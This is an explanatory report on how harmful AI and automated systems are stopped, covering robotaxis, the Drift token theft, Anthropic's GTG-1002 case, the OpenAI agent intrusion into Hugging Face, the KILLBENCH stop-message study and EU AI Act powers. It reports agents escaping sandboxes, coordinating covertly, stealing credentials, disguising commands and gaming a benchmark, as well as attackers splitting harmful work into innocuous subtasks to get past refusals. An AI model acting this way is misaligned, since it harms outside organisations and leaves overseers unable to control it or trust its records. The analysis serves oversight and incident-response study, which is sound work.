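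California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for suspending Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, the company had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required an immediate suspension. Cruise could request a hearing, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and police could impound any vehicle operated in violation of it. Cruise could still test vehicles with a safety driver behind the wheel.

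The suspension had no end date. To be reinstated, Cruise had to explain the cause of the accident, show how it had tested its changes and account for the incomplete disclosure.

The order applied only in California, but on 26 October Cruise paused its driverless vehicles in every market, including Arizona and Texas. Its supervised vehicles kept running. Cruise then recalled all 950 units of the driverless software. It said the updated version would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October, and promised to install it before any driverless vehicle returned to service.

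Three separate controls had now operated, each with a different scope.

| Control | When it took effect | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own stopping routine | After 1.78 seconds, and for good after 8.8 seconds | One robotaxi | Every other vehicle with the same software |
| The regulator's suspension | After 22 days | Driverless vehicles in California | Supervised testing; driverless vehicles in other states |
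| The operator's fleet-wide pause | After 24 days | Driverless vehicles in all markets | Supervised vehicles |

Cruise, the operator, had the broadest control and the earliest information, but it acted last. It spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the same thing could happen again. Unlike Knight Capital's trading program, the fleet was not visibly doing damage while engineers looked for the cause. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so another within weeks was unlikely. But every driverless vehicle had the fault, and Cruise did not know how rare it was until the review was finished. Until then, Cruise could have set its vehicles to stay stopped after any collision with a possible pedestrian, instead of shutting down the whole fleet, if its software could be changed that quickly.

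Perez finds that when AI causes physical harm and nobody stops it, what is missing is mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. The robotaxi case fits that pattern during the nine seconds of the collision, but not during the next three weeks, when Cruise had both the authority and the means to pause its fleet, as it eventually did.

After the collision, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

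### Limiting Tesla's Autosteer

A manufacturer can also restrict one function and leave the vehicle in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was concerned that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks, particularly away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

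Owners could keep driving because they could steer by hand. A robotaxi without a safety driver lacks that fallback, so disabling its automated steering means taking it off the road.

Distributing the update quickly did not show that it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy after crashes involving updated cars. The agency also noted that part of the remedy required the owner's consent and that drivers could easily reverse it. A restriction that drivers can undo is a weak way to confine the system when the problem is driver inattention.

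### When many vehicles stop at once

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has become the main robotaxi operator in San Francisco. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) allowed it to serve the whole city, and Cruise received the same permission that day. Two of Waymo's stoppages in 2025 show the difference between confining a fleet and halting it.

In June 2025, after people set fire to several of its vehicles during protests in Los Angeles, Waymo withdrew from the downtown area and continued to operate elsewhere in the city. A geofence works well when the danger is confined to a known area, as it was here, because the company can exclude that area and keep most of its service.

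On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and in traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. According to Waymo, the vehicles could treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights that day. But they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and a sudden rise in these requests caused delays.

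Asking a person before moving would have helped the woman under Cruise's robotaxi. This precaution works for isolated incidents because somebody is free to answer, but it can fail when many vehicles ask at once. If 10 remote workers can each handle one request a minute and a power cut produces 25 requests a minute, 300 vehicles will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one in the queue will wait half an hour. The waiting vehicles block streets that fire engines need, even though each is following a cautious rule.

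An operator can prepare by reserving staff for emergencies, giving priority to vehicles that block a junction, and specifying what a vehicle should do if nobody answers. It can also act before the queue forms, by no longer accepting new passengers in the affected area and routing empty vehicles around it as soon as it learns of a power cut. Vehicles with passengers can finish their trips or drop the passengers off at a safe place nearby.

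This is generally better than sending every vehicle the same command to stop immediately. If the fault could make any vehicle swerve into a crowd, an immediate halt may still be right, but the operator must then clear the roads. If each of 20 recovery crews needs half an hour per vehicle, moving 300 vehicles takes seven and a half hours.

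## Exploitation: stolen access keys and misused accounts

An attacker who loses one way into a system can look for another. In August 2025, a thief used access keys held by Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy customer records from other companies. A month later, Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude models to break into organisations. Neither case began with a malfunction. Drift kept chatting with website visitors, and Claude carried out programming tasks whose purpose the hackers had disguised.

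### Tokens that worked without the chat agent

Drift, a product of the American company Salesloft, answers questions from visitors to a client's website. To record visitors' details, it needs access to the client's other systems, such as its customer database at Salesforce or its email at Google. The client grants this access with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password. There is usually an access token, which expires fairly soon, and a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens. If an operator cancels only the access token, a thief who has the refresh token can use it to get another.

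The attacker first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and later into Drift's cloud servers, where it took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), gives dates for the misuse and the first response. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the merged company's security page, cover the later steps.

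| Date in 2025 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems | Clari/Salesloft |
| 8–18 August | The attacker copies customers' Salesforce data | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | The attacker gets into a few Google email accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens | Larsen and colleagues |
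| 28 August | Salesforce disconnects Drift, then every other Salesloft product | Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Clari/Salesloft |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other products | Salesforce |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online | Clari/Salesloft |

Salesloft announced the detection and the first revocation on the same day, so it apparently noticed the problem on 20 August. Salesforce credits its own security staff with spotting the unusual activity. In either case, the decision to revoke access came soon after detection, but detection was slow. The revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and two days after the last, so a faster decision would have prevented very little harm, unlike at Knight Capital.

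Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce wrote of "a small number of customers". Both may be accurate, because Google was counting possible victims and Salesforce has far more than 700 customers.

Switching off the Drift chat agent on 8 August would not have stopped the copying, because the thief was sending requests directly to Salesforce from other computers, with a valid token attached. Salesforce's servers accepted the token and returned the data without involving Drift. Somebody had to make those servers reject the token to stop the copying.

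Customers could have made the stolen tokens much less useful by accepting them only from Drift's network addresses. Salesloft later told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, and it now recommends a similar restriction to users of its Clari product. Such a restriction would not stop a thief who sends requests from inside Drift's own cloud account, which this attacker had also entered.

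### A first stop that was too narrow

Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. It revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google's email service. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had received no notification but investigated. Its Salesforce data was safe, but it found one email account exposed through Drift Email.

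Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft could not cancel these keys itself. Each customer had to cancel its own keys at the service that had issued them, so the speed of this part of the shutdown depended on how soon hundreds of administrators read their messages.

The first reinstatement also came too early. On the day it revoked the tokens, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, although it did not yet know how the attacker had obtained the old tokens. Anyone still inside Drift's servers could have taken the new ones too. There is no public evidence that this happened, but Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Revoking the tokens may therefore have ended the theft of Salesforce data without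 removing the attacker from Drift.

On 28 August, Salesforce went further and disconnected all Salesloft products. Sales staff using Salesloft could still phone and email prospects, but their records stopped updating and their forecasts became stale or unavailable. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious activity in these other connections. Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application and confirmed that its systems were separate from Drift's.

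Salesforce had good reason to disconnect both Salesloft products until somebody had checked that they were separate. Google had just shown that the first estimate of the damage was too small, and the attacker had had access to Salesloft's code for months. In hindsight, the broader cutoff blocked ten days of harmless use. Salesforce could have disconnected Drift alone if Salesloft had been able to prove in August that the products were separate.

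Revoking every Drift token could not recover the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and saw it search the copied records for passwords and cloud-service keys, which customers sometimes paste into technical support requests. These credentials keep working after Drift's tokens are revoked, so each victim had to search its own records and revoke any it found.

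Salesloft restored Drift's chat and reporting first, then gradually reconnected it to other services. By then, Salesloft had replaced its credentials, improved its logs and reduced what privileged accounts could do. CyberScoop noted in September that the company had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary mentions that the attacker used personal access tokens, which are keys to such an account, but does not explain how the attacker obtained them. Salesloft has since stopped using these tokens.

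### GTG-1002 and the limits of an account ban

In the second case, the attackers were customers of the AI service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

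The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They claimed to be testing their clients' defences and split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. It did not publish the number of accounts or the date of each ban, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the hackers kept working after detection. At its peak the operation made several requests a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands" a second and corrected this a day later. At two requests a second, an account left open for another hour can send 7,200.

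Banning accounts one at a time stops some of the misuse early, but it warns the attacker, who can move to other accounts before investigators find those too. Waiting to ban them all at once avoids the warning but lets the intrusions continue. Anthropic's choice to ban them gradually seems right for an operation that had already broken into several organisations.

The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but did not close the openings it had made in victims' networks. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to those networks to other teams. Only the victims could lock those teams out, so notifying them was as much a part of containment as banning the accounts.

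### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Several security specialists objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its story. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to recognise an intruder. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could already detect them. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without these traces, an organisation could not find out whether it had been a victim too.

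Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. His accusation is about the company's motives and does not show that any particular claim is false.

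Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since those partners could look for the intruders. It does not help organisations without such an agreement, and the public must still rely on Anthropic for the number of targets, the share of work done by AI and the effect of the bans. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, has an entry for the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's description.

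The Drift theft is much better documented. Google and Salesloft published the IP addresses the thief had connected from, so any customer could search its own logs for them. Three companies also gave accounts that outsiders could compare.

### Four ways to shut an attacker out

Revoking a credential and banning an account are localisation controls, because the service continues for everybody else. Disabling a function or withdrawing a product can be done with less knowledge of the attacker, but it disrupts other users more.

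| Control | What the operator must know first | Harmless use lost | How the attacker can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one credential | Which credential the attacker holds and which systems accept it | One connection, until its owner sets it up again | With another stolen credential, or one created while inside |
| Ban an account | Which accounts the attacker uses | None if the account is the attacker's own; all of the owner's work if it is hijacked | Through a new account, a stolen key or another company's model |
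| Disable one function | Which function the attacker depends on | That function, for every customer | Through another function that reaches the same data |
| Withdraw the product | Only that the attack depends on the product | Everything the product does, for everybody | With credentials and data already taken, or through the same weakness after an unrepaired product returns |

An operator under attack rarely knows enough to shut off only the accounts the attacker is using. If an attacker has ten accounts and investigators have an independent 80% chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 11% of the time.

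A broad stop can still do little harm if unaffected users recover quickly. For example, if a thief has stolen the tokens of 700 of a chat agent's 5,000 business customers and investigators have identified only 630 of them, revoking just those tokens would leave 70 customers exposed. Revoking all 5,000 would protect the 70, but the 4,300 unaffected customers would have to reconnect, which would take about 700 hours in total at 10 minutes each. Taking the product offline for 11 days, as Salesloft did, would deprive each of those 4,300 customers of 11 days of service. An operator that is unsure which tokens a thief holds should therefore usually revoke all of them immediately, and withdraw the product if the thief may still be able to steal the replacements.

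Banning an account can punish someone whose access key was stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used an AI key stolen from one company for roughly three weeks to attack others, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Banning the accounts would have cut off the owners too, whereas revoking the stolen keys would have left the owners' other keys working.

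Revoking stolen keys does not always shut attackers out. Some of these attackers created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access after the keys were changed. One group's malicious software stayed on victims' computers and sent the attackers each new login after the victim had reset the old one. The political hacker had also tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring the earlier version would have let the hacker back in. An operator has to clean the machine and check the backups before issuing new keys.

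In one case, an attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Revoking that token the next morning would not be enough to shut the attacker out, because by then they would no longer need it.

A banned group can also take its methods to another service. According to Klein, the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation was the human work of building the software that directed Claude. The group still had this software after the ban and could adapt it to an open-weight model, which no ban could stop it from using. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

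### Why an earlier security test says little

A security test typically checks whether an outsider can get in without permission, but software treats someone with a stolen token as an authorized user. Salesforce stressed that the Drift theft did not involve a weakness in its own platform, which can be true even though thieves copied its customers' data. A customer could have tested its own Salesforce system thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the theft began in another company's GitHub account.

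Clari/Salesloft lists annual tests by outside specialists among its current precautions, but even a perfect result in January would not show whether someone stole a token in June.

Testing before release can miss new methods of misuse. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to refuse harmful requests, but the group GTG-1002 split its harmful work into many ordinary ones, each of which could pass a test that judges requests separately. The group's sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed it, but that pattern existed only once the system was in use. Prolonged testing doesn't solve this problem, as the bypass that preceded the Fable 5 order showed.

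An operator can test whether revocation works by issuing a token for a dummy account, revoking it, and then trying both the access token and the refresh token at every connected service. If either still works an hour later, a thief could also use a stolen token for at least an hour after it was revoked.

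## AI agents that reached outside systems: detection, tracing and stopping

In July 2026 a group of AI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It could tell that the intruders were AI agents, but not who was running them. OpenAI was running them and could have stopped them directly, but it did not know what they were doing.

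OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws with a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark scored the agents' work.

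Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a malfunction, but to Hugging Face it looked like exploitation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face did not have to determine the motive before it acted.

### Nine days to find the operator

The two companies' accounts fit together as follows.

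| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | | After an outage, staff take the agents' shared software server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of its production systems | |
| 16 July | Discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | |
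| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | | Receives a new alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials found by OpenAI | Concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts real security alerts from routine ones. To reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried commercial AI models. Their safety filters, meant to confine the models to harmless uses, could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the attack commands the company needed to analyse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

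OpenAI had the means to stop its agents throughout, and it had received warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June led staff to the right test two weeks before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the messages' significance when they dealt with the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

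On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had used them. Its evidence also included an outside account used by OpenAI's agents and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was the source. The companies had been in contact three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

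In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers and said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both claims are true, but they concern different events. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff detected an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its servers, but OpenAI was still running the test that had produced them.

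Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and read more than a thousand records of the agents' work. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and the team's remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

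### The Medicare portal and the September training run

OpenAI took much longer to learn of an earlier incident. On 18 June its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, it took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 to report it. A faster kill switch would not have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI did not yet know about the access.

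On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction, and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI controlled the run, so it did not need another organisation's evidence to find out whose agent it was. When Hugging Face was compromised, it took nine days from the start of the compromise to discover the operator. During that time Hugging Face could protect itself but could not ask the operator to switch anything off.

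### When agents share their work

Stopping one agent may achieve little if others can continue its work. In the July incident, one agent started the message board that the attackers mainly used, and another later became its chief coordinator. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with the coordinator. Stopping the coordinator would probably have slowed the group, but hundreds of agents already had the messages and could have assigned work themselves.

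Stopping many agents at once may not be enough either. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why, but the compromise of Hugging Face continued into the next day. OpenAI had also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and some of them found the message board and joined in. So an operator has to block new runs as well as end the current ones.

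OpenAI's clean-up shows how much a complete stop involved.

| What the stop had to reach | What was there in July | Who could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The test runs, and six software containers that agents had created | OpenAI |
| Queued tasks | Further launches of the same test | OpenAI |
| Shared messages | 311 repositories that agents used to communicate | OpenAI |
| Credentials | 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; keys to Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI for the accounts; Hugging Face for its keys |
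| Copies | Other versions of the research model behind most of the attack | OpenAI |
| Effects elsewhere | Programs on Hugging Face's servers; copied code and data; files in an outside account | Mostly Hugging Face and the other owners |

Shutting down the model's copies took longest. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and had blocked all new launches by the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. Staff then found one more version, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI could shut down every known copy because it held them all, but it could not have recalled a model whose weights were openly available.

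Material that a stopped agent leaves behind can also help later agents. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared software server, and used them to regain administrator access.

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI could delete its own copies but could not undo the disclosure. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. That limited the harm, but Hugging Face still had to replace credentials across its systems and advised its users to replace theirs.

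### Naming an agent and cancelling its access

Hugging Face might have found the operator sooner if each request had carried an agent identifier, a code that names the agent and the company responsible for it. The operator's network equipment has to add this code after the request leaves the agent, because an agent that attaches its own could leave it out or copy another agent's. Identifiers would still have failed for some of the July traffic, because OpenAI's agents relayed requests through other companies' websites and used credentials belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users. Hugging Face's logs would have pointed to those websites or users instead.

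Identifiers are more dependable inside the operator's own systems. Before the incident, OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the shared software server. An operator cannot tell from a shared credential which agent made a request, and cancelling it cuts off every agent that uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July. With separate credentials, an operator can cut off one agent and let the others continue.

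Central revocation builds on this. One service issues all the credentials an agent receives, keeps a list of the systems that accept them, and can cancel them together. Staff then don't have to search for each credential during an emergency, but the service can cancel only those it issued. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI could not have cancelled those from its own list; only Hugging Face or the users could have, as with the customers' own keys in the Drift theft.

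An operator can then choose how much to stop:

- Ending a session stops one run of an agent, which suits an isolated error such as a wrong command in a single task.
- Stopping an agent ends all its sessions and cancels its credentials. This is enough if the agent works alone and has not started programs elsewhere.
- Suspending an account, or a whole test, stops every agent launched under it, including harmless ones.

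When agents cooperate, the choice between stopping them one by one and suspending the whole test depends on how many the operator might miss. If staff try to stop 1,200 agents individually and find 95% of them, 60 remain. In July, a little over 50 agents had joined the main message board and exchanged more than a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message. The remaining 60 could rebuild the group before staff found them. Suspending the whole test is safer, and it disrupts little because no customers depend on an internal test.

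The operator also needs records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each describes. An investigator can reduce the problem by comparing an agent's transcript with logs kept by the network and by the systems the agent contacted.

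### A deadline for ruling out a false alarm

OpenAI's new procedure addresses the decision that went wrong on 27 June. Monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

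Under this rule, staff pause a test when they are unsure. In June, staff knew that agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, but they let the test continue. An unnecessary pause would have wasted only some research time.

On 19 July, the same deadlines would have required staff to pause the test by 13:03, an hour after the alert. They began stopping it at 17:37. At 14:43, agents had stolen credentials that gave them access to 956 stored secrets, including keys to OpenAI's systems. A pause at 13:03 would have prevented this if it had reached all the runs involved. To help staff reach all such runs, OpenAI is developing tools that halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

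OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is assessing its own system in hindsight, and a page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. OpenAI also says that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, and OpenAI would still have needed a way to stop them.

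OpenAI has also become slower to restart work. After the outage on 4 July, it repaired the shared server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, before its leaders had understood what the agents' messages meant. The next day agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Some of them came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so deleting the board had not removed what the model had learned. Since the attack, OpenAI has considered each type of work separately, even lower-risk cyber tests, before allowing it to restart with monitoring and restricted network access.

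### Asking an agent to stop

A website owner who cannot identify an agent's operator might instead use a message on a web page to tell the agent to stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested this idea with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data, and put a stop message on the second web page that each agent visited. They also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the messages interrupted legitimate work.

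The study used four kinds of agent: an ordinary one that reads text, one with standing instructions to ignore stop messages, one that processes both text and images, and one built on a model without the usual safety training. The underlying models included GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The stop messages were a direct command, a legal warning, a string of text optimised by computer to provoke a refusal, and a hidden message designed to make the model conclude that its task was illegitimate.

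Some agents refuse a harmful task before they see any message, so the main measure excludes them:

adjusted halting rate = share that stop as soon as they see the message ÷ share that do not refuse beforehand

Suppose 40 of 100 agents refuse before seeing the message, 30 stop on reading it, 10 stop partway through the task and 20 finish the task. The message stops 30 of the 60 agents that see it, a rate of 50%. An agent that stops partway does not count as a success because it may already have done harm.

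None of the messages worked reliably. Whether an agent stopped depended partly on chance and varied greatly with the underlying model, and every message also disrupted agents doing harmless work. A website could expect worse results, because the researchers made sure that the agents saw the message. For example, if 80% of agents would stop after reading a message but only half visited the page that displayed it, the message would stop 40% of them, and 420 agents in a group of 700 would continue.

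Lee and colleagues call such a message an external kill switch because it comes from outside the agent. But it works only if the agent cooperates, so it is not a deactivation control in the sense used here. If a message could stop every agent, anyone could shut down legitimate agents by posting it on a popular page. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the control has to be outside the model.

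The control must also be beyond the agent's reach. For example, a stop command may never arrive if it travels through a server that the agent administers. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's own security-monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that a capable model may attack the systems that control it, and to use several independent safeguards.

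### A proposal for larger losses of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for events in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident was far smaller, since OpenAI could still shut down its agents once it understood the problem. It still allows a limited check of some of the plan's assumptions, which nobody has tested in an event of the size the plan addresses.

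In the plan, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial systems, he recommends increasingly severe measures that stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. These begin with closer monitoring and isolation, continue with cutting off networks and computing power, and could end with shutting down the electricity supply.

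OpenAI's agents would have been hard to classify. They were trying to score well on a test, and METR found no aim of taking control from people in their main projects. But they looked for ways to alter their own records, and they restored communications that OpenAI had removed. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two categories can overlap. A responder who treated the July outage as an accident and chose a quick reset would have repeated OpenAI's mistake of 7 July. Gruetzemacher's rule that responders should eliminate the threat before they relax containment fits this case better than choosing between the two categories.

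Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of his plan, but assumes that the response should work even when both work poorly. Hugging Face's experience partly supports him, because the company contained the intrusion without finding the operator. But it had to detect the intrusion first, and OpenAI did nothing to contain the attack while unaware of it. An automatic circuit-breaker needs a signal to trigger it, so it can fail too when detection is poor. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to detect in time.

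His containment measures target what an AI system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They don't require the system to cooperate, but responders have to know which infrastructure it is using, and the most drastic measures would harm many people who also rely on it. Cutting the power to OpenAI's test machines on 12 July would have stopped the agents there, but nobody knew until 20 July that those were the machines to switch off. Even with the power cut, Hugging Face would still have had to remove the programs the agents had left on its servers.

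## What the law requires: stopping approved systems, and emergency orders

Hugging Face could shut the intruding agents out of its own servers, but it had no power to make their operator switch them off. A public authority can force an operator to do so if a law allows it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities such powers, one of which applies even to a system that complies with every rule in the Act. In the United States and Britain, legislators have proposed emergency powers to shut down powerful models or the data centres that run them, but none of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

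### The EU AI Act after approval

The Act's most detailed rules concern high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses it.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the article sets no time limit for the halt. It also doesn't expressly require the stop to work independently of the system, so a provider might argue that a stop command interpreted by the system itself is enough.

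Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. It does not need proof of the risk or anyone's permission to suspend use. Each deployer still has to choose which of its employees will make that decision.

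Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so existing customers can keep using the system, while a recall also takes it out of service or disables it for them. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

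Article 82 covers high-risk systems that the authority finds compliant but still dangerous. After consulting the public body that protects the rights concerned, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. It can set a deadline, but Article 82, unlike Article 79, has no maximum time limit.

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with their duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure suits risks that develop over months better than risks that must be stopped the same day.

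An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Provision | Who must or may act | What they can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
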